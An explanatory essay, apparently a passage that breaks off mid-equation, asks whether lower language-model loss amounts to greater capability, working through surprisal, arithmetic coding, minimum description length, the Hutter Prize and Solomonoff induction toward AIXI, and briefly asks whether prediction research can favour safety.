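# Is better compression the same as greater capability, and can research on prediction favour safety?

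## What prediction, compression and capability mean

A language model is a large neural network that assigns probabilities to what comes next in a piece of text. Developers train it on an enormous amount of writing, adjusting it after each batch to assign a higher probability to the words that actually came next. This is a form of self-supervised prediction, which means training a model to predict hidden or upcoming parts of its data without human labels. Today's chatbots and coding assistants are all first trained this way.

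Predicting text well is mathematically the same as compressing it well, which means storing it in a small file from which a computer can restore every character. Whether either is the same as being capable became a practical question in late 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that AI companies use a measure of prediction to help set shared limits on development. He described most AI methods as ways of harnessing the intelligence that comes from training a compressor on a very large body of data. Jared Kaplan, his counterpart at Anthropic, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the measure is an excellent research tool but has drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

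### Scoring a prediction

Language models work on tokens: common words, pieces of rarer words, punctuation marks. A program known as a tokenizer splits the text into them, and at each position the model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate". After the first three words, one looks up the probability that the model gave to "chocolate". The surprisal of that token is the negative logarithm of the probability:

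$$\text{surprisal}(x_t) = -\log_2 p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token that actually came next and $x_{<t}$ is everything before it. With a base-2 logarithm, surprisal is measured in bits. A token with probability 1 has a surprisal of zero, and each halving of the probability adds one bit. If the model gave "chocolate" a probability of 1/8, the surprisal of "chocolate" is 3 bits.

The loss, or cross-entropy, is the average surprisal over all $T$ tokens of a text. Machine-learning researchers usually take natural logarithms, which changes the unit from bits to nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits):

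$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(x_t \mid x_{<t}), \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{\text{loss}}$$

Perplexity converts the loss into something like a count of options. Suppose a model gave three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The surprisals are 1, 2 and 3 bits, the average is 2 bits, and the perplexity is $2^2 = 4$. A model that gave four tokens, including the correct one, a probability of 1/4 each at every position would have the same perplexity.

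Pachocki put the log-perplexity of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, at about 0.99. Log-perplexity is another name for the loss, so the same conversion gives a perplexity of $e^{0.99} \approx 2.69$ and a loss of $0.99 / \ln 2 \approx 1.43$ bits per token. The figure applies only to the text OpenAI used, a fixed sample of its own code that it had held out of training (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, 2026).

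Losses per token have an awkward property, which the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz raised on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026): different tokenizers give different scores. Imagine a text of 400 bytes (a byte is eight bits, enough for one plain English character). One tokenizer cuts it into 100 tokens and another into 80, and two models each need 120 bits of surprisal to get through the whole of it. The first has a loss of 1.2 bits per token and a perplexity of 2.3. The second has a loss of 1.5 bits and a perplexity of 2.8, and looks worse, though the two predicted the text equally well. Dividing by bytes removes the problem:

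$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{\text{total surprisal in bits}}{\text{bytes of raw text}} = \frac{\text{loss in nats}}{\ln 2} \times \frac{\text{tokens}}{\text{bytes}}$$

Both models score 0.30. If GPT-3.5's tokens averaged four bytes each, its 0.99 nats per token would be about 0.36 bits per byte, compared with 8 for the uncompressed text.

### Why a better predictor makes a smaller file

The link with compression goes back to the American mathematician Claude Shannon. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, founded information theory, and its source coding theorem sets the limit on lossless compression. If a source produces symbols with known probabilities, no code can use fewer bits on average than the entropy of the source, which is its expected surprisal:

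$$H = \sum_x p(x)\,\log_2 \frac{1}{p(x)}$$

If a source emits four letters with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, a code that ignores the probabilities uses two bits for every letter. The code words 0, 10, 110 and 111 use an average of 1.75 bits per letter, which is the entropy of the source. The length of each code word in bits equals the surprisal of its letter.

This match depends on the probabilities being powers of two. A letter with probability 0.9 has a surprisal of about 0.15 bits, and no code word is 0.15 bits long. Arithmetic coding, a method from the 1970s, avoids this problem by encoding the whole message as a single number between 0 and 1. The encoder divides this interval among the possible letters in proportion to their predicted probabilities. It keeps the part for the letter that occurred, then divides that part in the same way for the next letter.

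In this example, the message is TEA and the alphabet is A, E and T, in that order. A good predictor gives the first letter a probability of 0.3 for A, 0.2 for E and 0.5 for T, so the interval for T runs from 0.5 to 1. After T, it gives A 0.2, E 0.7 and T 0.1, so the interval for TE runs from 0.6 to 0.95. After TE, it gives A 0.8, so the interval for TEA is the first 80% of the interval for TE. A second predictor, which has learned nothing, gives every letter a probability of one third at each step.

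| Letter | Good predictor | Interval left | Uniform predictor | Interval left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 | 1/3 | 0.667 to 1 |
| E | 0.7 | 0.6 to 0.95 | 1/3 | 0.778 to 0.889 |
| A | 0.8 | 0.6 to 0.88 | 1/3 | 0.778 to 0.815 |

To write the result in binary, the encoder repeatedly halves the range from 0 to 1, writing 0 when it keeps the lower half and 1 when it keeps the upper, until the remaining range fits inside the final interval. The good predictor needs only three bits, 101, which specify the range from 0.625 to 0.75. The uniform predictor's interval is narrower, so it takes five bits, 11001. A much worse predictor that gave each of these letters a probability of 0.1 would end with an interval one thousandth wide and need ten or eleven bits, more than the six it takes to write three letters at two bits each.

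The receiver decodes the message by running the same model again. The number 0.625 lies in T's part of the first interval, E's part of the second and A's part of the third. The receiver therefore needs a copy of the model, so a count of the total storage must include the model's size.

The width of the final interval is the product of the probabilities, here $0.5 \times 0.7 \times 0.8 = 0.28$. Its negative logarithm is the sum of the surprisals, $1 + 0.51 + 0.32 = 1.84$ bits. Rounding to whole bits adds less than two bits for the entire message, which is negligible in a long file. The compressed length is therefore approximately the loss multiplied by the number of tokens. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a paper on compression with language models, concludes that performance depends almost entirely on the quality of the predictions.

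The equivalence also runs the other way. Any compressor, even one whose designer never thought about probability, implies a predictor. Let $\ell(x)$ be the length in bits of the compressed version of $x$. One defines the probability of a next symbol by how little it lengthens the file:

$$p(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = 2^{\,\ell(x_{<t}) - \ell(x_{<t}x_t)}$$

A compressor can be used to predict text, because the fewer bits a letter adds to the compressed file, the more probable that letter is. If adding an "e" lengthens the file by one bit and adding a "q" lengthens it by four, then "e" has probability 1/2 and "q" 1/16. In *Language Modeling Is Compression*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) generated text this way with gzip, a standard compression program. Given almost 2,000 bytes of a Wikipedia article on the House of Lords, gzip continued it with gibberish, while language models continued it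 with plausible sentences about peers. The paper also warns that there is no strong theoretical guarantee that a model that compresses existing text well will generate good text, because small errors accumulate when a model builds on its own output.

### The floor under every predictor

Entropy limits predictors as firmly as it limits codes. When the true probabilities are $\rho$ and the model's are $\hat\rho$, the expected loss splits into two parts:

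$$\text{expected loss} = H(\rho) + D(\rho \,\|\, \hat\rho)$$

The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures the model's error. It is never negative and is zero only when the model's probabilities are the true ones. For example, a coin that lands heads 90% of the time has an entropy of 0.47 bits per toss. Predicting heads with probability 0.9 gives an expected loss of 0.47 bits per toss, while predicting 0.5 gives 1 bit and an overconfident 0.99 gives 0.68. During a lucky run of heads, the loss per toss can fall below the entropy, but no predictor has an expected loss below it.

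Nobody knows $\rho$ for human writing, so nobody knows the floor or can tell from the loss alone how much remains to be learned. A drop in loss from 0.9 to 0.8 would be two thirds of the remaining possible improvement if the floor were 0.75, but only one seventh if it were 0.2.

### Language models as compressors

Delétang and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, used the equivalence to compress data with language models of the time. They took a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, small greyscale patches of photographs, and recorded speech. For the language models, they cut the data into pieces of 2,048 bytes and compressed each piece by arithmetic coding. The largest model was DeepMind's Chinchilla 70B, which has 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and was trained on text. The table gives compressed size as a percentage of raw size. For the four conventional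 programs, it shows results on uncut data, which they generally compress better.

| Compressor | Text | Images | Audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 |
| LZMA2 (used by 7zip) | 23.0 | 57.9 | 29.9 |
| PNG (made for images) | 42.9 | 58.5 | 32.2 |
| FLAC (made for audio) | 89.5 | 61.9 | 30.9 |
| Small Transformer, 3.2 million parameters | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 |
| Chinchilla 70B | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 |

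In the abstract, Chinchilla compresses images to 43.4% of their original size and audio to 16.4%. These figures do not match the paper's results table, but on either set, a text model beat programs designed for images and sound. Chinchilla's output for random data, which cannot be compressed, was 100.8% of the original size. The small Transformer (the type of network behind most language models), trained only on Wikipedia, compressed Wikipedia better than any of the conventional programs did but more than doubled the size of everything else. Low loss on one kind of text is therefore poor evidence of general ability. The paper attributes Chinchilla's ability to compress such varied data to in-context learning, in which a model picks up patterns in new data from earlier parts of the same input, without any change to its parameters.

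These results are from 2023, and a smaller model now does about as well on new text. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) used Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, to compress news articles published a year after the model's release. It achieved 0.60 bits per byte, or 7.5% of raw size, compared with 2.47 for zstd, a modern conventional program, and 3.03 for gzip. On *Finnegans Wake*, James Joyce's novel in a largely invented language, the same model achieved only 1.87 bits per byte. The figures quoted here from both studies exclude the size of the model itself.

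### Pretraining and reinforcement learning

Developers train a modern language model in stages, and the first, pretraining, uses this loss. The network starts with random parameters. It receives a stretch of text and assigns each token a probability based on the earlier ones, and the software computes the loss. Backpropagation then calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect that loss, and the software adjusts every parameter slightly to lower it. The correct answer is always the token that comes next in the text, so training can run over trillions of tokens without anyone labelling them. Because the loss is the compressed length of the text, Delétang and colleagues describe this as training with a maximum-compression objective. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Given a question, it may answer it, or it may add more questions, as if continuing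 an exam paper.

Reinforcement learning (RL) comes after pretraining. The model writes complete attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The grader may be a set of tests that runs the model's code, a check of the final answer to a mathematics problem, or a second model that estimates what people would prefer. There is no existing text to match, so an answer in words that no human would have chosen is rewarded as much as any other answer with the same score. Kaplan lists solving science problems, writing code, and being helpful, honest and harmless among what models learn at this stage, and points out that the pretraining loss does not depend on RL.

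### Three things that go by the name of capability

Capability is how well a system performs the tasks people set it. Researchers usually estimate it from scores on benchmarks, which are standard collections of test problems. The word "capability" covers at least three different things, which relate to prediction in different ways.

Knowledge is the kind of capability closest to prediction. A model that has learned that Ulaanbaatar is the capital of Mongolia will give that name a higher probability after "the capital of Mongolia is", which lowers its loss.

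Problem solving means working out an answer that the model has not stored, such as a proof or a fix for a faulty function. Text contains many worked solutions, and predicting the last line of one is easier for a model that can do the working. But the loss is an average over all tokens, and few of them depend on solving the problem. Suppose a page of 1,000 tokens ends in a one-token answer, and a model raises its probability for that answer from 1% to 90%. The model now usually gets the answer right, where before it almost never did, yet its loss on the page has dropped by only 0.0045 nats per token. Predicting punctuation slightly better could produce the same drop.

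Agentic capability is the ability to pursue a goal over many steps by choosing actions and correcting course. For example, an agent told only that a website is slow has to find the cause, change the code, run the tests, and notice if the repair has broken something else. Small differences in reliability compound over many steps. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 100 steps without a mistake in 37% of attempts, compared with 90% of attempts if it gets each step right 99.9% of the time. A system that notices its mistakes and recovers from them can complete the task more often than this, but tests of single answers barely measure that skill.

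In Raschka's rough account, pretraining gives the model knowledge, later training lets it access that knowledge, and the harness (the software that connects a model to tools and carries out its commands) lets it apply the knowledge. On this view, the base model already contains nearly everything of value. Kaplan describes RL as a stage that teaches, so more of a model's skills could come from RL rather than pretraining.

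### The two questions

The claim that better compression is greater capability may mean any of three things. The weakest is that loss *correlates with* capability, meaning that among existing models, those with lower loss tend to score higher. This could be true even if lower loss did not make models more capable, since a company that can afford a larger pretraining run can usually afford more RL as well. A stronger claim is that lower loss *causes* greater capability, so that if developers reduced a model's loss and kept its later training and harness the same, its abilities would rise. Anyone who makes this claim has to specify which text the loss is measured on, as the small Transformer's results on images and audio show, and how the loss is reduced.

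The strongest claim, that compression is identical to capability, is false because one model can compress worse than another and still be more capable. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, imagines a model that never outputs the letter Z. It gives "zebra" a probability of zero, so the first "zebra" in the test text makes its perplexity infinite, yet it could be arbitrarily capable. A less contrived example compares two models on a series of yes-or-no questions. One gives the right answer a probability of 0.51 every time, so it always favours the right answer, but its loss is 0.97 bits per question. The other gives the right answer a probability of 0.99 on nine questions in ten and 0.4 on the tenth, so it is right only 90% of the time, but its loss is 0.15 bits per question. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from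 Wrong*, prove for a class of Transformers that perplexity can be an unsuitable basis for choosing between models.

Better compression is therefore not strictly the same as greater capability in the kind of models people build, though a version of that claim may hold for an ideal predictor. Whether better compression causes greater capability is still an open question. The first thing to establish is whether a model's knowledge, problem solving and agentic capability must all rise when developers lower its loss on varied text and hold everything else fixed, and how closely each follows the loss.

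The second question is whether any advance in self-supervised prediction can help people understand and oversee models more than it helps those models act as agents. Research is differentially safe if it advances safety by more, relative to dangerous capability, than the work it displaces. If every reduction in loss made models much better agents, safety researchers who improved prediction would strengthen the systems they hoped to control, and would need a large gain in oversight to compensate. If agentic capability comes mostly from later training, a smaller gain could be enough.

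## Minimum description length and the Hutter Prize

The compressed files from Chinchilla and Qwen3-14B look small only because their sizes exclude the models needed to decode them. This matters because a decoder can contain the text itself. A one-gigabyte program that only prints a particular one-gigabyte file would compress that file to zero bytes without capturing any pattern in it. A fair compression score therefore counts the decoder as well as the compressed data.

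### Paying for the model

The minimum description length principle (MDL) applies the same accounting to the choice of a model. Of all the models $M$ that might explain some data $D$, one prefers the model with the smallest total

$$L(M) + L(D \mid M), \qquad L(D \mid M) = -\log_2 P(D \mid M)$$

The first term is the number of bits needed to write down the model, and the second is the total surprisal of the data under that model. Together they make up a two-part code. Suppose the data are 1,000 coin tosses, 900 of them heads.

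| Model | Bits for the model | Bits for the tosses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | about 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Coin that lands heads 90% of the time | 7 | 469 | 476 |
| Plain list of the tosses | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |

Seven bits are enough to state a probability to two decimal places, and here they save 531 bits on the tosses.

The total must count each bit of the model as exactly one bit. Marcus Hutter, the computer scientist who funds the Hutter Prize for compression, explains why in the prize's question-and-answer page, *Human Knowledge Compression Contest*. If the model's bits counted for less, memorising the data would give the best score. In the coin example, a model could store the tosses in their 476-bit compressed form and then predict every one with certainty. This gains nothing when the model's bits count in full, but if each counted as half a bit, the total would be 238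 bits and would beat that of the model that found the pattern. If $M$ may be any program at all, the smallest possible total is essentially the Kolmogorov complexity of the data, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs them. No algorithm can compute that length in general, so a real score is only an upper bound on it.

Greene applied the two-part code to the Qwen3 models. The smallest, Qwen3-0.6B, compresses one megabyte of news from 2026 to 0.80 bits per byte, about a third of the size that the conventional program zstd produces. But its 600 million parameters add 600 megabytes at one byte each, which brings the total to 4,801 bits per byte, 600 times the size of the uncompressed text. The total for Qwen3-14B is 112,001 bits per byte.

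The weights (parameters) add a fixed number of bits, so they matter less as the text grows. If a longer text compressed like the sample, Qwen3-0.6B would save 1.67 bits per byte relative to zstd and would make up for its 4.8 billion bits of weights after about 2.88 gigabytes. The same arithmetic gives 60 gigabytes for Qwen3-14B. That model predicted all three of Greene's texts better than Qwen3-0.6B did, yet it would need about 530 gigabytes of news before its total size, including weights, fell below the smaller model's. The two-part code can therefore rank the better predictor last simply because the text is too short.

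### Learning in step

A sender can avoid transmitting the weights if the receiver learns them too. This is the idea of the prequential code, whose name is short for "predictive sequential":

1. Sender and receiver start with the same untrained network, the same random seed and the same training procedure.
2. The sender encodes the first batch of text using the untrained network's probabilities, which are poor, so this batch is expensive.
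3. The receiver decodes the batch. Both sides train on it, and their networks remain identical.
4. The sender encodes the next batch with the improved network, and the process repeats until the end of the file.

Nobody ever sends a weight. If $\theta_{t-1}$ stands for the weights just before the network trains on $x_t$, and $c$ is the length of the program, the cost is

$$L_{\text{preq}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} -\log_2 p_{\theta_{t-1}}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) + c$$

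Each term in the sum is the surprisal of a piece of text under the network, measured before the network trains on it. The sum is the area under the curve when training loss is plotted against the amount of text processed.

Suppose a network encodes four successive megabytes of a file at 3, 2, 1.5 and 1.3 bits per byte. Leaving aside the short program, the whole file takes 7.8 million bits, or 1.95 bits per byte, however many parameters the network has. If the finished network could encode the same text at 1.2 bits per byte, it would need only 4.8 million bits. The other 3 million bits were needed because the network started untrained. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, call this difference the regret. They prove that when a network fits its training data almost perfectly, the expected regret is an upper limit on the description length of the trained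 weights. In their tests on two collections of labelled photographs, the correlations between regret and the networks' generalisation error were above 0.9. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) uses the same subtraction to estimate how much information a model has absorbed from its data, but warns that the method is not rigorous.

The prequential code also resolves the old puzzle of how large networks can compress data well when they often have more parameters than training examples. In *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, Blier and Ollivier (2018) measured how many bits it takes to send the labels of 50,000 photographs, each in one of ten classes, to someone who already has the photographs. A code that treats the ten classes as equally likely takes 166,000 bits. A two-part code that stores each weight of an accurate network in 32 bits needs more than 428 million, and still needs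 over 14 million after the network is shrunk by an established method. The prequential code took 45,300 bits, 27% of the uniform code's total, with a network that classified 93% of new photographs correctly.

Blier and Ollivier conclude that the number of parameters is no obstacle to compression. The length of the prequential code depends on the mistakes a network makes while learning, so a million extra weights add no bits if they cause no extra mistakes. Memorising does not shorten the code either, because a network that can recall every random label it has seen is no better at predicting the next one.

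A slow start does lengthen the total code. The best network in the photograph experiment was predicting new labels better than uniform guessing after 1,000 examples, but its early errors had added so much to its code length that its total took 5,000 examples to catch up with that of uniform guessing.

### A contest over one gigabyte

Hutter has run a public contest on these principles since 2006. The task, set out in the Hutter Prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*, is to compress enwik9, the first billion bytes of a 2006 copy of the English Wikipedia, without losing a character. Entrants submit a compressor and an archive that unpacks itself, and the score is the combined size of the two. The rules allow 10 gigabytes of memory and 100 gigabytes of disk, and forbid graphics processors (GPUs), the chips developers use to train neural networks. The time limit depends on the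 machine's speed and comes to about 49 hours on one core of the test laptop.

An entry that beats the record by some percentage wins that percentage of €500,000, with a minimum of 1%. The total payout so far is €29,945. Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll set the current record of 110,793,128 bytes, or 0.89 bits per byte, in September 2024. Their program, fx2-cmix, uses context mixing, which blends the predictions of many small models. The record is 5% smaller than the best result of 2019.

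Matt Mahoney, a data compression specialist, ranks programs on the same file in his *Large Text Compression Benchmark*, which has no prize and no such limits on hardware. Its leader in March 2026 was NNCP, a Transformer-based compressor, with a total of 107.3 million bytes for the compressed file and decoder.

### Why a file size might measure intelligence

Hutter defines intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent acts well only if it can predict its environment, and predicting well amounts to compressing well. The mathematical form of this argument rests on Solomonoff induction, a theory of ideal prediction. Hutter also favours compression as a measure because people who disagree about what intelligence is can still agree on the size of a file.

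The Hutter Prize page removes twelve words from a Wikipedia passage about markup languages to show that compressing text takes understanding. Simple pattern matching recovers "HTML" and "XML", because both appear earlier in the passage. Recovering "represented" requires English grammar, "two" requires counting the types of character reference, and "attribute values" requires some knowledge of the subject. A program that can fill each kind of gap assigns higher probabilities to the missing words, so it produces a smaller file.

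Mahoney's argument goes through the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. He first made it in 1999, as Mahoney (1999), in *Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence*, and it takes one line of algebra. Suppose a machine knows the probability $P(s)$ that a person would produce any string of text $s$. Then for a question $q$ and a possible answer $a$ it can compute

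$$P(a \mid q) = \frac{P(qa)}{P(q)}$$

and draw its answers from the same distribution as a person would. The judge has nothing to go on. A perfect text predictor therefore passes the test.

The algebra is sound, but it applies to a perfect model of human conversation, whereas entries to the contest are imperfect models of an encyclopaedia. Even if a model's remaining error is small, it can be concentrated in the words that answer a question. Perfect imitation also would not make a machine better than the people it imitates.

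Mahoney also wrote, in *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark*, that a program that compressed the file as well as a person could predict it would have solved the problem of building a language model, though he distinguished this from building a model that is useful for a particular purpose. Shannon's experiments, in which people guessed the next letter of a text, put the entropy of English between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character, and Mahoney estimated it at about 1, plus roughly 0.25 for capitals and punctuation. The best programs now need less than 0.9 bits per byte, and nobody uses them to answer questions. But they may not yet match human prediction, because about a quarter of enwik9 is tables, links and other markup that follow simpler rules than prose, and Mahoney noted that nobody had measured how well people predict this file.

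### A record compressor that is not an assistant

*tufazip* (Tommy He, 2026) describes a program that compressed enwik9 to 105,388,353 bytes, or 0.84 bits per byte, including everything the decoder needs. The program ranked second in Mahoney's table when Tommy He submitted it in September 2026. *One gigabyte of Wikipedia losslessly compressed to 105.39MB* (Downing, 2026) reports that by late November a dozen hybrid compressors could beat it, but no compressor that used a neural network alone could.

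Its only predictor is a Transformer with 163 million parameters. Stored at one byte each, those parameters would take up more space than the entire result. He therefore combined the two codes. The decoder includes a small pretrained model whose 34 million parameters he compressed to 4.33 megabytes, about one bit each. The program copies that model's two layers into twelve separate layers, which continue to learn as it compresses the file, and the decoder repeats all of this learning. Compression and decompression each take about a week on two Nvidia B200 GPUs. The program is ineligible for the Hutter Prize, although it beats the record by 4.9%, about as much as all the winners since 2019 have improved it in total.

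This network does not make a capable assistant, though capable assistants come from the same kind of network, mainly because of the data it learns from. Developers train an assistant's base model on thousands of times as much text as enwik9 contains, and later training adds to that. This network is small, and almost all of its learning comes from one encyclopaedia as it stood in 2006.

The score also rewards learning enwik9 from very little, which is different from what a user wants. *ts_zip* is a compressor built on a language model of similar size, with 169 million parameters, trained beforehand mostly on English text. Not counting the model, it compresses the first tenth of enwik9 to 13.8 million bytes, compared with 14.9 million for NNCP, which learns as it goes. On the whole file, *ts_zip* needs 135.4 million bytes and NNCP only 106.6 million. Broad training gives *ts_zip* an advantage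 at the start, but NNCP overtakes it by continuing to adapt to the file. He calls compression of one file a limited measure of intelligence.

### What Hutter's critics object to

A lossless compressor has to reproduce everything, including misspellings, user IDs and the arbitrary order of the articles. Hutter replies that the file is very clean, that every contestant has to encode the same noise, and that apparent noise can be informative. In his example, typing "y" for "z" is a clue to the writer's keyboard and therefore their country, which may be related to the article's subject. Mahoney thinks the waste is small, since encoding a choice among 1,000 ways of wording a sentence takes only about 10 bits.

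At tufazip's rate, however, a sentence of 100 characters takes about 84 bits, so ten bits for its wording would be 12% of the total, more than twice the improvement in the prize record since 2019. A contestant could set a new record by predicting phrasing and markup slightly better. The Hutter Prize rules even permit a program that fails on every file except enwik9. Hutter expects the large gains to come from programs that learn general rules from the text, which seems right, but the contest now advances by a percent or two at a time.

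A more serious complaint is that the file is too small. Hutter considers a gigabyte of text roughly equal to the non-visual knowledge of an average adult, but modern models learn from far more. The essay *Towards a Better Hutter Prize* argues that counting the model's size in the score excludes the scale at which AI has improved, and that after 20 years the contest has had almost no visible influence on mainstream AI. A model one terabyte larger than its rival that saves 0.01 bits per byte would have to compress about 800 terabytes of text to make up for its extra size. Hutter replies that large networks should learn online, as in the prequential code, so that their weights don't add to the compressed size, and Tufazip shows that this works.

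It does not work within the contest's computing limits, though, and Hutter acknowledges that huge Transformers are too slow for them. He defends the limits as a way to reward ideas over spending, and notes that one of the most successful contestants had no computer with a gigabyte of memory. He also argues that GPUs favour algorithms that happen to suit them. These are good reasons for running a fair contest, but weaker ones for treating its results as a measure of machine intelligence, because much of language models' capability came from finding methods that improve with more computing power.

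### The compression that matters for capability

The claim that lower loss brings greater capability is about finished models. Someone who asks a model for help does not need to receive its weights, and is not affected by the mistakes it made early in training. The relevant quantity is therefore $L(D \mid M)$ alone, the finished model's loss on varied text it has not trained on. This is the height of the training curve at its end, not the area under it. A network that learns slowly but reaches a lower final loss can have a larger area under its curve and still be the better predictor.

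If the score doesn't count the model's size, a model can again do well by memorising the test text, so the text has to be one it hasn't seen. Hutter distrusts test sets for this reason, since copies of the same passage appear across the internet and even a secret test set may have leaked. Greene largely avoids the problem by using news from a year after the Qwen3 models were released, and *Towards a Better Hutter Prize* similarly proposes scoring models on future Wikipedia edits.

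Counting the model's weights toward the compressed size hardly matters at the scale of modern pretraining. The weights of Qwen3-14B add 112 bits per byte when spread over one gigabyte, but would add only about 0.01 over ten trillion bytes. That is a twentieth of the difference in loss between that model and Qwen3-0.6B on Greene's news articles.

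## The theoretical argument that ideal prediction amounts to general intelligence

A lower loss on unseen text makes a model more capable only if whatever lowered it also helps with other tasks. The theory of ideal prediction gives a reason to expect this. Ray Solomonoff, an American mathematician, published its foundations in 1964, and Hutter later extended it from prediction to action. The argument has four steps:

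1. Data that contain regularities have short programs that produce them.
2. An ideal predictor considers every program that fits the data so far and gives shorter programs more weight.
3. This predictor makes only a limited total error on any source that a computer could simulate.
4. Adding a rule for choosing actions turns the predictor into an agent that can achieve goals in any environment that a computer could simulate.

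The mathematics of prediction is sound, although no computer can carry it out exactly. The step from prediction to action is much weaker.

### Short programs

In symbols, the Kolmogorov complexity of a string $x$ (the length of its shortest program) on a universal computer $U$, meaning one that can run any program, is

$$K(x) = \min\{\,|p| : U(p) = x\,\}$$

A million digits of π have low complexity because a short program can compute them. A million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity close to a million bits, because no program that outputs them is much shorter than a list of the tosses.

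Most strings, like the coin tosses, can't be compressed much. There are $2^n$ strings of $n$ bits but at most $2^{n-10}$ programs that are ten or more bits shorter, so fewer than one string in a thousand can be shortened by that much. The claim that real-world data have short programs is therefore empirical. The evidence for it is that compressors work on text, photographs and recorded speech, which would be incompressible if they were typical strings.

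The choice of $U$ changes $K(x)$ by at most a constant that is the same for every $x$. One universal computer can imitate another by running a translation program, and the constant is the length of that program.

### Solomonoff's predictor

Many programs fit any given data, and they disagree about what comes next. A watch that shows one o'clock fits the theory that it is one o'clock, and also the theory that it is three o'clock and the watch is two hours slow. Rathmanner and Hutter use this example in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011). They trace the advice to keep every theory that fits the evidence to the Greek philosopher Epicurus, and point out that if one also believed all those theories equally, a watch would be useless. Solomonoff kept every theory but halved a program's weight for each extra bit of length. The probability of a string is then the total weight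 of the programs whose output begins with it, and the probability of the next symbol $a$ follows by division:

$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-|p|}, \qquad M(a \mid x) = \frac{M(xa)}{M(x)}$$

Equivalently, $M(x)$ is the probability that the computer's output starts with $x$ when its input is a series of fair coin tosses (Hutter, *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence*).

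Suppose the data so far are 0101010101 and only two programs fit. One is 10 bits long and repeats "01" forever. The other is 18 bits long and prints these ten digits, then only ones. Their weights are $2^{-10}$ and $2^{-18}$, a ratio of 256 to 1, so the predictor assigns a probability of 256/257, or 99.6%, to the next digit being 0. If it is 0, the 18-bit program is ruled out.

The guarantee for this predictor takes only a few lines to prove. Let $\mu$ be the true source of the data, which may be random, and let $K(\mu)$ be the length of the shortest program that computes its probabilities. That program is one of those in the sum, so $M$ never gives a string much less probability than $\mu$ does:

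$$M(x) \ge 2^{-K(\mu)}\,\mu(x)$$

Taking logarithms turns this into a limit on loss. The excess loss at each step is the surprisal under $M$ minus the surprisal under $\mu$. Over $n$ steps, these differences add up to the logarithm of a single ratio:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}\!\left[\ln \frac{\mu(x_t \mid x_{<t})}{M(x_t \mid x_{<t})}\right] = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\ln\frac{\mu(x_{1:n})}{M(x_{1:n})}\right] \le K(\mu)\ln 2$$

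The right-hand side does not contain $n$, so the bound stays the same however long the predictor runs. If a 1,000-bit program describes the source, the predictor's total expected excess loss is at most 1,000 bits, or 693 nats. Over a billion symbols, that averages at most a millionth of a bit per symbol. Leike's thesis *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows that when the source is deterministic, the number of wrong guesses is at most about 1.4 times the length of a program that generates the sequence.

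This result is remarkable because the predictor starts with no data and no knowledge of the subject. But it limits only the total error, not when the errors occur. It is also of little use if $K(\mu)$ is large compared with the amount of data, since a limit of 1,400 mistakes rules nothing out for a predictor that makes only 500 guesses.

### From predicting to choosing

To base a decision on a prediction, someone must also specify how bad each possible mistake would be, because the predictor supplies only the probabilities. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* gives the example of a patient whose test shows a 10% chance of cancer. If missing a cancer has a loss of 1 and needless treatment a loss of 0.01, the expected loss is 0.009 with treatment and 0.1 without it. The doctor should therefore treat the patient, even though the patient probably does not have cancer.

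Once the costs are fixed, ideal prediction does lead to good decisions, provided that the decisions don't affect what happens next. If each cost lies between 0 and 1, the total cost of acting on $M$ and the total cost of acting on the true probabilities obey

$$\left(\sqrt{\text{Cost}_M} - \sqrt{\text{Cost}_\mu}\right)^2 \le 2K(\mu)\ln 2$$

For a source with a 100-bit description, someone who knew the true probabilities might incur a total loss of one million. Acting on Solomonoff's predictions would then increase that loss by at most about 2.4%. Weather forecasting roughly fits this setting, because carrying an umbrella does not change the weather.

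An agent's actions do change what happens next, and they also determine what it gets to observe. Hutter's AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideal agent for this harder case. At step $k$ it chooses an action $a_k$, receives an observation $o_k$ and a reward $r_k$, and continues until a final step $m$. Its rule, which *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) presents as an equation that fits on one line, is

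$$a_k = \arg\underbrace{\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}}_{\text{planning}}\ \underbrace{[\,r_k+\cdots+r_m\,]}_{\text{reward}}\ \underbrace{\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m} 2^{-|q|}}_{\text{prediction}}$$

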